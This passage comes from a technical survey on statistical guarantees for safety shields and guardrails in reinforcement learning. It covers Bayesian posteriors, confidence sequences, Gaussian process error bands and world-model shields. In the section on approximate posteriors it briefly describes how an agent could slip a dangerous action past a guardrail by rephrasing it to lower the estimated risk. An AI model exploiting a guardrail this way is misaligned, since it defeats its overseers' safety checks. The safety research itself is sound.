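Checking a posterior repeatedly does not make it wrong, provided that the prior matches the environments the shield will face. In one fixed environment, however, repeated checks can raise the error rate far above δ, as they do with an ordinary confidence interval. Comparing the posterior with the prior, instead of reading off a posterior quantile, gives a bound that holds at every update, whatever the true environment is.

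### Why the stopping rule drops out

Suppose an agent has tried the action in the slip example 92 times and slipped once. With a uniform prior, the 95% quantile of the slip probability q is then just under 5%, so a shield that uses this quantile allows the action. The posterior is the same whether the designers planned 92 trials or the shield checked after every trial and stopped at the first favourable result. The probability of the whole record is the probability of the outcomes times the probability of stopping there given those outcomes. Only the first factor depends on q, so the second cancels in Bayes' rule. As *Rejection odds and rejection ratios* explains, a stopping rule can make certain data especially likely, but it does so under both hypotheses being compared.

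Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald (2018), in *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors*, distinguish this property from calibration, which concerns how often hypotheses with a given posterior probability are true. Suppose two hypotheses are equally probable at the start, and an experimenter stops when the posterior odds are 19 to 1. Each dataset with those odds is 19 times as probable under the favoured hypothesis as under the other. The same ratio holds for all such datasets combined, so the favoured hypothesis is true in 95% of these cases, whatever the stopping rule.

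In the slip example, a shield with a uniform prior could check after every trial and allow the action once the posterior probability that q > 5% is at most 5%. If slip probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, at most 5% of the actions it allowed would be unsafe, with q above 5%, even in an endless run. It would allow fewer than 0.3% of all unsafe actions.

### The same shield in one environment

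Suppose q is fixed just above 5%. If the shield checks only once, after 58 trials, it wrongly allows the action with probability 5.1%. If it checks after every trial, this probability reaches 12.2% within 180 trials and keeps rising. With the more optimistic Beta(1, 19) prior, the probability is 12.9% for a single check after 40 trials and reaches 23.6% within 162 trials if the shield checks after each one.

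As with a single check, averaging over the prior hides this. At q = 10%, checking the uniform-prior posterior after every trial raises the error probability only from 0.22% to 0.28% over the whole run. Repeated checks therefore increase the error probability most where the risk barely exceeds p, and a wrong decision there does little harm. But a guarantee that the shield's error rate is at most δ in every environment no longer holds.

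De Heide and Grünwald (2020), in *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians*, showed the difference with a simulated fertiliser trial. They compared the hypothesis that a new fertiliser doesn't affect the height of wheat with the hypothesis that it does, using a standard prior for the effect size. They collected data until the posterior odds reached 10 to 1 or they had 25 observations. When they drew the effect sizes from the prior, the odds were calibrated. When they fixed the effect at 30 cm, the stated odds were on average well above the true odds in runs that stopped early. The discrepancy was much smaller with a fixed sample size.

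They argue that this matters because most priors are chosen partly for convenience. Some depend on the stopping rule. For a slip probability, the popular Jeffreys' prior is Beta(½, ½) if the number of trials is fixed, but it takes a different form, with infinite total weight, if testing ends after a fixed number of slips. Anyone using it in a shield would have to know why data collection stopped.

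In *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, an earlier version of the paper, De Heide and Grünwald (2017) suggest testing whether people believe their priors by asking if they would bet on them. They asked several Bayesians who use Jeffreys' prior about a bet that is favourable under it, and most declined. The uniform prior in the slip example would probably fail this test too, because it gives even odds that the drone slips more than half the time, and few engineers would bet on that.

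*Five Bayesian Intuitions for the Stopping Rule Principle* (Wagenmakers, Gronau and Vandekerckhove, 2019) defends the Bayesian position that the decision to stop collecting data does not affect the strength of the evidence. It notes that researchers trained in frequentist methods may suspect that stopping once the evidence looks compelling biases the results.

The defence is weaker for the kind of test a shield needs. Bayesian Spectacles' *Preprint*, a blog post about the 2019 paper, compares two tests on the same simulated data. When the null hypothesis names one exact value and is true, the evidence increasingly supports it, so an experimenter waiting for the opposite result will probably never get it. When the test is only whether an effect is positive or negative, and the true effect is zero, the evidence wanders at random, and an experimenter who waits long enough can reach either conclusion.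 Testing whether q is above or below p is the second kind of test, and the evidence wanders in this way when q is close to p.

### Comparing the posterior with the prior

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, show how to get a frequentist guarantee from the same posterior. For each candidate value q, the program calculates

Rₙ(q) = prior density at q / posterior density at q after n trials

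The ratio starts at 1 and rises if the data count against q. The confidence set contains every value q with Rₙ(q) < 1/δ. With δ = 5%, the program excludes a value once its posterior density has fallen to a twentieth of its prior density.

To see why this works, let P(x) be the probability of outcome x if q is true, and let P̄(x) be its probability under the current posterior. When x occurs, Bayes' rule multiplies the posterior density at q by P(x)/P̄(x), so the ratio is multiplied by P̄(x)/P(x). The gambler's wealth changed in the same way in the earlier betting game, with the posterior's prediction as the rival value, so the game is fair or worse if q is true.

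The ratio at the true value is therefore a nonnegative supermartingale, and by Ville's inequality it ever reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ.

With a uniform prior and no slips in n trials, the posterior density at q is (n + 1)(1 − q)ⁿ. The program therefore excludes q = 5% once (n + 1) × 0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05. The uniform mixture has the same condition, so the shield again needs 158 slip-free trials. By then, the posterior probability that q exceeds 5% is only 0.03%.

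The table compares the two ways of using a posterior for several beta priors, with p and δ both at 5%.

| Prior | Prior mean of q | Slip-free trials, 95% quantile | Slip-free trials, ratio rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(2, 1) | 67% | 91 | 263 |
| Uniform | 50% | 58 | 158 |
| Beta(1, 19) | 5% | 40 | 93 |
| Beta(1, 59) | 1.7% | 0 | 75 |

In every row, the ratio rule has at most a 5% probability of ever excluding the true q. A prior chosen in advance, like the initial spread of money in the betting game, affects only the width of the set and therefore the number of trials needed. Even with the Beta(1, 59) prior, the ratio rule requires 75 trials. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas recommend a uniform prior to users who have no idea what the true value is, but note that a riskier choice has a relatively small downside.

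The method also needs a prior that gives some weight to every value of q, because the ratio is otherwise zero divided by zero. A program can avoid this by computing an equivalent form of the ratio, the average likelihood of the data under the prior divided by their likelihood under q. Designers who are certain that q is at most 4% then still get a valid bound if it is really 10%, although their posterior would never move above 4%.

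*Gambling-Based Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Vectors* (2024) uses the same ratio for outcomes with several categories, such as the drone's possible next cells. A program could also calculate one ratio for an entire MDP, but this can require far more data. Suppose there are 1,000 actions with independent uniform priors, and each has the same number of slip-free trials. To clear one action, the program must exclude a model in which that action has a 5% slip probability and the other 999 never slip. This model predicts the other 999 records perfectly, much better than the uniform priors do, so the one action's trials must provide enough evidence against the model to outweigh that advantage. Each action would need about 242,000 slip-free trials, compared with 305 if the program calculates separate ratios and divides δ among them.

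Chugg and colleagues use similar tools to bound an average over the posterior. Their result limits the expected error of a predictor drawn at random from a distribution that may depend on the data, and it holds for all such distributions and sample sizes at once. The margin grows with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the distribution has moved from a prior fixed in advance. Even when designers tune the simplest version of the bound to the sample size, a predictor with no observed errors needs 600 trials for a 5% bound if the divergence is zero, and 1,600 if it is 5. Because the bound covers only the average, it can hold even if the distribution includes a dangerous predictor.

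### A bound for theories about the world

Bengio and colleagues apply Ville's inequality to whole theories about the world. They assume a finite or countable list of theories, one of which, τ*, is true. Their guardrail, like a shield, rejects actions that are too likely to cause harm. Their main result doesn't assume independent observations, because an agent's choices affect the data it sees.

They first prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

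posterior weight of τ* ≥ δ × prior weight of τ*, at all times

This is the ratio argument with weights instead of densities. If τ* has a prior weight of 10% and δ is 5%, its posterior weight will probably never fall below 0.5%.

The guardrail uses this to decide which theories it may ignore. It ranks them by posterior weight and keeps a theory if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the prior weight of τ*, then with probability at least 1 − δ the set of kept theories contains τ* at all times. When it does, the highest probability of harm that any theory in the set predicts is at least as high as the true probability, for every action and at every time.

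For example, suppose three theories have posterior weights of 90%, 9% and 1%, and predict that an action will cause harm with probability 1%, 30% and 100%. The posterior mean is 4.6%, so a shield with a 5% threshold on the mean would allow the action. With α = 5%, the set contains the first two theories and the bound is 30%. With α = 0.5%, it contains all three and the bound is 100%.

The designers can't check the condition on α directly, because they don't know which theory is true and so don't know its prior weight. With 1,024 equally likely theories and δ = 0.05, α must be below 0.05/1,024, or just under 0.00005. If the weights are unequal, the guarantee covers only theories whose prior weight exceeds α/δ. Raising α means the guarantee covers fewer theories, while lowering it keeps more implausible theories in the set.

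More data may not resolve this overcaution. A theory with a prior weight of one in a thousand might agree with the leading theory about everything seen so far but predict disaster from an untried action. The data can't lower its weight relative to the leading theory, so a guardrail with a small enough α will block the action indefinitely. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem and suggest that demonstrations by a human mentor might help.

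The guarantee fails if the true theory has no prior weight, and the posterior may then never converge. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and a prior that allows only two theories, in which heads has probability p or 1 − p. Each toss moves the log of the posterior odds one step up or down at random, so the posterior comes close to certainty about each theory in turn, infinitely often. A guardrail that relied on this posterior would keep switching between allowing and blocking the same action.

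### The exploding bandit

The experiment by Bengio and colleagues uses a bandit, a task in which the agent repeatedly chooses among "arms" with unknown average rewards. There are ten arms, each described by ten features that are either 0 or 1. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features count, and an arm's average reward is how many of those features equal 1 for that arm. Each reward the agent receives is this average plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each possible hidden list corresponds to a theory, and all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 are equally likely at the start.

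If a single reward exceeds a set limit, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The limit is roughly the average reward of a typical episode's best arm, so the most rewarding arms are also the most dangerous. An episode lasts at most 25 steps and ends early if the guardrail rejects every arm. The experiment included 10,000 episodes for each of several guardrails and rejection thresholds.

When α was close to 1, the guardrail took into account few theories besides the most probable one, rarely rejected an arm and allowed frequent explosions. When α was close to 0, it rejected almost every arm, so there were few explosions and little reward. For values in between, it performed much like a guardrail based on the posterior mean, sometimes better and sometimes worse. Even a guardrail based on the true theory allowed many explosions with a 10% threshold, because the threshold applied to each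 step, and 25 steps with a 10% risk each give a 93% chance of an explosion.

In a separate test, the agent chose arms at random, and the researchers compared the bound with the true probability of harm. The theorem guarantees that the bound is high enough with probability at least 1 − 1,024α, which is no guarantee once α reaches about 0.001. For larger values of α, the bound still held far more often than the theorem required, but mostly because of the less dangerous arms. For arms with a true harm probability of 50%, where the guardrail mattered most, the bound was usually too low when α was large.

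These conditions favour a Bayesian method, because the hidden list came from the prior and the program could calculate the posterior over all 1,024 theories. The experiment shows what α does, but it doesn't test what happens when the prior is wrong or the posterior is approximate.

### Mentors and approximate posteriors

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes an agent that hands control to a trusted mentor, instead of stopping, when its uncertainty indicates that pursuing reward is risky. The agent uses a universal prior, which in the usual construction gives some weight to every computable environment, so the true environment is very unlikely to be left out. The paper proves that the agent's average shortfall compared with the best mentor shrinks to zero. It also proves that the agent's own reward-seeking policy won't trigger any given event with a simple enough description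 before a mentor has done so. The protection is therefore only as good as the mentor's conduct, and computable approximations of the agent remain future work.

Another line of work trains a neural network to approximate the posterior. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that estimates the probability of statements instead of pursuing goals. In a follow-up, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), the guardrail withholds an answer if giving it would raise the log-odds of harm by α or more compared with abstaining. This α limits added risk and is unrelated to the α used to select theories. If abstaining carries a 0.1% risk and α is 0.7, the guardrail withholds answers that raise the risk to about 0.2% or more. The designers have to set α low enough to allow for errors in the network's estimates.

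The martingale proofs assume an exact posterior, so they don't cover such errors. An exact posterior must obey the law of total probability, which means that its probability of harm equals the average of the probabilities under each possible explanation, weighted by how probable each explanation is. *Latent Coherence* (2026), which tests frontier language models against this law, points out that a predictor that violates it gives answers that depend on how a question is broken down. An agent could then get a dangerous action past the guardrail by presenting it in a form that yields a lower estimate. Even a network that obeys the law perfectly can give the true theory far less weight than the data justify. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to correct for these errors and how to stop an agent from learning to exploit them.

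## What does the error band of a Gaussian process model guarantee?

The methods described so far count how often each transition occurs. Counting doesn't work for a drone whose position and speed can take any value, because the drone almost never returns to exactly the same state. Its model has to predict what happens in one state from measurements in nearby ones. Gaussian process regression is a common tool for this. It predicts a value for every state and puts an error band around it. Designers can justify the band with a prior or with a limit on the roughness of the true function, and the two justifications require different widths.

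### A mean, a standard deviation and a multiplier

Let f(x) be the quantity to learn, such as the drone's next speed, where x stands for the current state and action. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of points have a joint normal distribution. Its kernel k(x, x′) sets the correlation between the values at x and x′. A popular choice is the squared exponential kernel

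k(x, x′) = exp( −distance² / (2ℓ²) )

where the length scale ℓ determines how far the influence of a measurement reaches. After measurements y with noise variance λ, the posterior for f(x) is normal, with mean and variance

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ k(x)

Here K contains the kernel values for all pairs of measured points, k(x) contains the kernel values between x and each measured point, and I is the identity matrix. The error band is μ(x) ± βσ(x), where the multiplier β sets the width.

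Before any measurements, σ is 1 everywhere. After one measurement with λ = 0.01, it is 0.10 at the measured point, 0.48 half a length scale away and 0.99 two length scales away. The measured values y don't appear in the formula for σ, so σ stays the same even if the true function is much rougher than expected under the kernel. In that case, β must be larger for the band to contain the function.

### Two readings of the same band

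In the Bayesian reading, the true function is a random draw from the prior. A normal variable is more than β standard deviations from its mean with probability at most exp(−β²/2). For a finite number |D| of inputs, a union bound over all inputs and steps then gives the multiplier that Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, use (they write β for its square):

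βₜ = √( 2 ln( |D| π² t² / (6δ) ) )

With 1,000 inputs and δ = 5%, the multiplier is 4.6 at the first step and 6.3 at the hundredth. A multiplier of 2 is enough only for a single input at a single step.

In the frequentist reading, the function is fixed, and the designers know a limit on its roughness. Each kernel defines a space of functions, called its reproducing kernel Hilbert space, whose norm ‖f‖ measures how rough f is relative to that kernel. Under the squared exponential kernel, a function that falls from +1 to −1 over 1.2 length scales has a norm of at least 2. If the same fall happens over 0.2 length scales, the norm is at least 10.

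Without noise, the error at x is at most ‖f‖ × σ(x). Noise adds a second term. If the norm is at most B, Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, prove that the band is valid with

βₜ = B + R √( 2(γₜ₋₁ + 1 + ln(1/δ)) )

where R limits the noise. The information gain γₜ₋₁ is the largest value of ½ ln det(I + K/λ) for any t − 1 measurement points, and it expresses how much that many measurements could reveal about f. Chowdhury and Gopalan call the prior "only an aid to algorithm design", because their guarantee doesn't require the function to come from it.

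Both formulas hold for all inputs and all steps at once, so the band is a confidence sequence for an entire function. The factor t² in the first formula corrects for the repeated checks. In the second, a martingale inequality covers the whole run, even if the program chooses each measurement based on earlier ones. Only the second formula gives a guarantee for one fixed environment, because the first averages over functions from the prior. Neither assumption implies the other. For example, over a continuous range of inputs, a random draw from the squared exponential prior has an infinite norm with probability 1.

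### When users choose β by habit

Early bounds for fixed functions were too wide to use. Srinivas and colleagues give the multiplier √(2B² + 300γₜ₋₁ ln³(t/δ)) for this case. With B = 1, noise of at most 1, γ = 10 and δ = 5%, it is about 1,150 at step 100, compared with 6.3 under Chowdhury and Gopalan's formula.

Many users therefore set β to a constant. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, found values of 2, 3 and 4 in implementations of SafeOpt and its variants. SafeOpt is an algorithm that tunes a system, such as a robot's controller, by trying out settings. It starts from settings known to be safe and adds others only when the lower edge of their error band meets a safety threshold. With an arbitrary β, the safety guarantee no longer holds.

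Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and, for each, 10,000 noisy datasets of 100 measurements. With β = 2, the true function went outside the band at one or more points in 27% of the datasets on average. They also ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each of 100 functions, with δ = 1% whenever they calculated β from a norm bound B. In the table, performance is the share of the gap between the safety threshold and the function's maximum that SafeOpt's final choice closed.

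| Method | Runs that never got started | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

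With B = 2.5, the average violation rate was below δ, but the rate for the worst function was 13 times δ. The low average doesn't protect an operator whose robot has that function. Using the correct norm prevented violations but raised β above 10, and in almost a third of the runs the band was too wide for the algorithm to start. Even the correct norm isn't enough if the kernel is wrong. In a further test, violations returned when the length scale was four times too long.

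Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to turn realistic engineering knowledge into a numerical limit on the norm, although mathematicians can express it in many ways, for instance as an energy that penalises high frequencies. Two later algorithms, *PACSBO* (2024) and one by Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), estimate the norm from data instead. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, which presents the second algorithm, proves statistical guarantees for its estimate. Any such guarantee needs a further assumption, because a finite dataset can't rule out a narrow spike between the measured points, and a narrow enough spike can make the norm arbitrarily large.

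### A limit on the slope

LoSBO, the alternative that Fiedler and colleagues propose, doesn't use the Gaussian process to decide what is safe. It needs a Lipschitz constant L, which is a limit on how steeply the function can change, and a limit E on the size of the measurement noise. A measurement y at x then implies

f(x′) ≥ y − E − L × distance(x, x′)

If y is 1.0 above the safety threshold, E is 0.1 and L is 2, every setting within a distance of 0.45 is safe. If L and E are correct, this holds with certainty, not just with probability 1 − δ. The Gaussian process is used only to choose which safe setting to try next, so a poor β can waste trials but can't cause a violation. The experiments ran LoSBO with β = 2, the same value that led to violations in SafeOpt.

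Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the true function and added 10%, so their experiments don't show that users can find it. For real machines, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) suggests deriving L from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. Estimating it from trials on the machine would be circular, because L is needed to keep those trials safe. Still, L is easier to specify than a norm, because engineers can often say how fast a temperature or a braking distance changes.

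### From error bands to a shield

A shield has to look several steps ahead. Reed and Lahijanian (2024), in *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics*, do this by turning error bands into an interval MDP. They assume a known norm bound and random disturbances of limited size. Their program divides the state space into cells and calculates where the predicted mean and the disturbances could take the system from each cell under each action. Given the error band, the upper limit on the probability of reaching another cell is the probability of a disturbance that could lead there, and the lower limit is the probability of one that must.

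The program then removes actions until even the riskiest remaining policy has a worst-case violation probability below p. This prevents the agent from taking one acceptable risk after another, as it could in the chain of four states. Reed and Lahijanian call the result the maximal set of safe policies, but there can be more than one such set. In the chain with p = 11%, the shield could allow the dangerous action in any one of the four states, but not in two.

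Unusually, their intervals treat a wrong band as a new random event at every step. With two state variables and an error budget of δ = 1% for each, the upper limit on the probability of moving to any cell, however far away, is at least 1 − 0.99², or about 2%. In the actual environment, the band is either right or wrong, and if it is wrong, the true transition probabilities may lie outside the intervals. Over an endless run, even a tiny probability added by δ at each step makes a violation certain in the worst case. The program can certify permanent safety only if δ is zero or too small to affect the calculation.

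The error bound also treats the kernel as given, although the kernel includes a trained neural network. In the smaller of the two experiments, the network's training data included the measurements that the program later used for the predictions. The bound doesn't account for a network that has adapted to the noise in those measurements. Training the network on separate data would avoid this problem.

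In that experiment, with two state variables, the shield allowed no violations from a million random starting points over 1,000 steps each. The larger experiment simulated an Earth-observing satellite with six state variables, 35 actions and 125,000 data points per action. Building the interval MDP of 51,450 states took 17 hours. The shield guaranteed safety for only the next two one-minute steps, with p = 5%, and found a suitable action in 59.6% of the states. All 1,000 shielded satellites nevertheless survived ten orbits of random actions, while all the unshielded ones failed. When Reed and Lahijanian required permanent safety, the program found no safe action.

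In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) learn the Gaussian process while the agent acts. Their shield allows an action if a backup controller could then return the system to a region known to be safe. It predicts an ellipsoid of likely states for each step and checks that no ellipsoid touches an unsafe area. Their theorem assumes that the error band is valid, but their implementation sets the ellipsoid's width from the tail of a one-dimensional normal distribution. For cart-pole, a balancing task with four state variables, an ellipsoid meant to hold 99.999% of the probability holds only 99.89%, even if the model is exactly right. With the shield, there were no violations at the end of training in any of ten tasks, but some occurred early on, before the model was accurate.

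### Calibration as an assumption

*ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) separates the safety argument from the way the band is built. A model is all-time well-calibrated, in the paper's terms, if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true dynamics lie inside the bands of all episodes at once. Given such a model, the ActSafe algorithm keeps every dynamics function that fits all the bands so far and calculates a policy's highest expected cost under any of them. It starts from policies known to be safe and adds a new one only if it is close enough to a policy whose worst-case cost is below the limit by a margin. Within this safe set, it first explores where the model is least certain and later optimizes for reward.

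The idealised rule allows only tiny changes to the policy. Suppose an episode has 100 steps, each step costs at most 1, and a policy's cost is 5 below the limit. A new policy may then shift the next state by an average of at most 0.05% of the noise's standard deviation. The guarantee also covers only the expected cost of each policy.

For a Gaussian process, calibration follows from a norm bound, so the problem that Fiedler and colleagues describe applies here too. For neural networks, As and colleagues refer to separate calibration methods. Their proof therefore depends on those methods producing a band that holds everywhere and in every episode.

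### A kernel average with a known slope

Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, replace the Gaussian process with a simpler estimator. Their algorithm, CoLSAFE-MDP, estimates the safety of a state as a weighted average of the measurements within a distance λ, here called the bandwidth. If N measurements lie within that distance and all count equally, the error is at most

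Lλ + (σ/N) × √(1 + N) × √( 2 ln( (2|S|/δ) × √(1 + N) ) )

where L is a known Lipschitz constant, σ now limits the noise and |S| is the number of states. With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds for all states and all times, with no norm bound. For the values in their experiment on a grid of 400 cells, the margin is 0.33 after one measurement, 0.14 after ten and 0.10 after a hundred. It never falls below Lλ = 0.08, because the average includes neighbouring states whose true values may differ. A smaller bandwidth would lower this floor, but fewer measurements would then count towards each state.

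The agent may enter a new state only if the Lipschitz constant and a nearby certified state together imply that the new state is safe, and only if the agent can get back afterwards. Murali and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never enters an unsafe state during the entire run. This is stronger than a guarantee that every policy meets a limit on average cost. The proof relies on the assumption that only the safety and reward of each state are uncertain and that the agent's moves are known and deterministic, which isn't true of a drone in gusty wind.

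In a test on Martian terrain data, where slopes above 29° counted as unsafe, the algorithm explored without a violation in 0.79 seconds. A Gaussian process method with a fixed confidence parameter took 10.73 seconds and had one violation. Murali and colleagues report 1,979 certified safe states for the algorithm and 674 for the Gaussian process method, but the 40-by-40 grid has only 1,600 cells, so the first figure can't be a count of distinct cells. They used the same L as on the artificial grid. The guarantee applies on Mars only if the tangent of the slope changes by at most 0.08 over one bandwidth, roughly the difference between slopes of 25° and 29°.

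## What do shields built on ensembles and learned world models guarantee?

A drone that steers by camera has no table of states, and its designers may not know which variables describe its situation. A common solution is a world model, a neural network that compresses each image into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how an action will change that state. A shield can use this model to simulate what might follow a proposed action. The simulation covers only a sample of the possible futures, and the model may be wrong about all of them. More samples reduce the sampling error, but the theorems about these shields assume that the model's error is small.

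### Simulating the next thirty steps

*Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) uses a world model called DreamerV3. Its encoder turns the current image and a memory of earlier ones into a latent state. A second network predicts the next latent state without an image, so the program can simulate future states. Another network predicts a cost, which is 0 in a safe state and a fixed amount C in an unsafe one. The designers have to label states as safe or unsafe, but they don't have to supply transition probabilities.

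Before each action, the shield works as follows:

1. It simulates m futures of H steps. Each begins with the proposed action and continues with the task policy, which the agent trains to earn reward.
2. It adds up the costs in each future, giving less weight to later ones.
3. It counts a future as safe if the total is below γ^(T−1) × C, the cost of one violation at step T, where γ is the discount factor.
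4. It allows the action if the share of safe futures is at least 1 − p + ε, where ε is an allowance for estimation error. Otherwise, a backup policy trained to minimise cost chooses the action.

The experiments used m = 512, H = 15, T = 30, p = 10% and ε = 9%. The shield therefore allowed an action only if at least 99% of the futures were safe, which meant that at most 5 of the 512 could contain a violation.

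Prediction errors build up in long simulations, so the simulations stop after 15 steps. A safety critic, a network that estimates the expected future cost under the task policy, covers the remaining steps. However, an expected cost is a poor basis for deciding whether a simulated future is safe. With γ = 0.99, the limit in step 3 is about 0.75C. If every simulated future ends in a state with a 50% chance of a violation, even a perfect critic returns at most 0.5C, and the shield counts all the futures as safe. The program also uses the lower of two critics' estimates, which prevents excessive caution but makes such misses more likely.

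This shield simulates what the agent would actually do, whereas earlier shields assumed that the agent would follow the safest continuation. In the chain of four states, this shield would estimate a 34% risk for an agent that planned to take the dangerous action every time. But the check doesn't cover the backup policy, which also has to be learned and may be poor early in training.

### Monte Carlo error and model error

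The total error in the estimated risk has two parts:

|estimate − true risk| ≤ |estimate − model's risk| + |model's risk − true risk|

The first part is the Monte Carlo error, which comes from simulating a limited number of futures. By Hoeffding's inequality, an estimate from 512 futures is within 6 percentage points of the model's risk with 95% confidence. With a hundred times as many futures, it is within 0.6 points.

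The second part is the model error. Goodall and Belardinelli's theorem assumes that, in every state, the total variation distance between the model's prediction and the truth is at most α = ε/n, where n is the number of steps. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two assign to any set of next states. If the assumption holds, the theorem states that the estimate is within ε of the true risk with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that

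m ≥ (2/ε²) × ln(2/δ)

For ε = 9% and δ = 5%, this requires 911 futures. The experiments use 512, for which the formula gives only δ = 25%, but Hoeffding's inequality is loose for rare events. If the model's risk were 10%, the probability of seeing at most 5 violations in 512 futures would be about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷, so Monte Carlo error hardly matters for this shield.

Model error matters much more. Suppose the drone has a 0.3% chance of crashing at each step, but the training data contains no crashes and the model predicts none. The distance is then 0.3%, the most the theorem allows for 30 steps. However many futures the program simulates, none contains a crash, so the estimated risk is zero. The true risk over 30 steps is 1 − 0.997³⁰, or 8.6%. If the missed risk were 1% per step, the true risk would be 26%.

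The theorem's proof puts the model error at no more than nα/2, which is 4.5% in the first case. This bound is too low by a factor of about two, because the proof compares average distributions of states while the risk depends on whole paths. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) extends the approach to continuous states and actions and limits the Kullback-Leibler divergence to ε²/(2n²). This stricter condition implies a total variation distance of at most 0.15% for the same ε and n, which is small enough for the theorem to hold.

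Checking such a condition would take a great deal of data. The 2023 paper gives a sufficient number of trials for an environment with a table of states. With four actions, four possible next states, α = 0.3% and δ = 5%, that number is about 11.5 million trials of each action in a single state. The agents in the paper's experiments took 10 million steps in total. Goodall and Belardinelli call the assumption "quite strong" and suggest that it may need to hold only in states that matter for safety. Heck and colleagues note that shields with learned models can be provably safe if the model's accuracy is formally guaranteed.

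### What the latent state leaves out

Training DreamerV3 on images reduces the divergence between the latent state it predicts and the one it infers after seeing the next image. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that this divergence is an upper bound on the divergence for the true states. But training reduces the average divergence over the recorded data, which doesn't guarantee a bound that holds in every state, least of all in states the agent has never visited.

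The proof also assumes that the latent state keeps everything that past images reveal about the true state. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) examines what happens when this assumption fails. ("Safety filter" is the usual name for a shield in robotics.) If a ball that will hit a block and a ball that will just miss it have the same latent state, a filter that uses only the latent state and the action must treat them alike, so it either allows a dangerous push or blocks a harmless one. Further training of the filter cannot fix this. Of three designs compared on a visual navigation task, a separate encoder trained only on safety labels best separated safe and unsafe cases, and its filter blocked the fewest safe actions.

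### Atari and Safety Gym

The 2023 experiments used five Atari games with rules such as "don't crash the car". The table shows the number of violations in 10 million training steps. The penalty method discourages violations during training but doesn't block actions.

| Game | No shield | Penalty | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 16,802 | 12,638 |
| Double Dunk | 877,499 | 359,018 | 66,248 |
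| Enduro | 167,933 | 174,217 | 132,147 |
| Kung-Fu Master | 427,476 | 567,559 | 10,936 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 64,679 | 40,147 |

The shield reduced violations in every game, by 21% to 97%, and never lowered the best score more than trivially. In Seaquest, the best score rose from 4,860 to 145,550. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

The violation counts don't show whether the shield met its 10% threshold. Ten million steps contain about 333,000 stretches of 30 steps, so the threshold would permit violations in roughly 33,000 of them. Three of the five counts exceed that, but one stretch can contain several violations. The counts also include early training, when the model, the critics and the backup policy had learned little.

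The 2024 experiments used Safety Gym, where a simulated robot steers towards a goal past hazards. The original shield performed erratically. Goodall and Belardinelli suspect that the task policy kept heading for a hazard while the backup policy kept braking, so they also penalised the task policy for predicted violations. On the easiest task, the shield with a simple penalty averaged 9,354 violations over five runs of a million frames, compared with 24,996 for the penalty method without a shield. Its average reward was slightly lower (17.3 compared with 19.2). On the other two tasks, it had 43% and 60% fewer violations but also earned less reward.

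In the later *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli base the check on the backup policy instead of the task policy.

### What ensemble disagreement measures

A single network gives no sign that its prediction is based on little data. An ensemble is meant to provide one. The program trains several networks on the same task, starting from different random weights, and each predicts a mean and a variance for the next state. The total variance of their combined prediction is

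average of the predicted variances + variance of the predicted means

The first term represents chance in the world, and the second represents disagreement among the networks. In gusty weather over familiar ground, five networks might all predict that a drone will move about 2 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, so chance is large and disagreement is small. Over unfamiliar ground, they might predict 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3 metres, each with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, so disagreement is much larger than chance.

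An ensemble is at best a rough substitute for a posterior. Ordinary training fits each network to the data instead of weighting all models by Bayes' rule, and the networks differ because of their random starting weights, which aren't chosen to represent prior knowledge. With five equally weighted networks, each carries 20% of the probability, so the ensemble can't represent a danger with a 5% posterior probability.

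The slip example shows how networks can agree and still be wrong. After 18 trials without a slip, every network that fits the record closely will predict a slip probability near zero, so the networks will barely disagree. Under a uniform prior, the 95% quantile of the posterior for the slip probability is still 14.6%. Training each network on a different random resample of the trials, a common way to increase variety, doesn't help because none of the resamples contains a slip.

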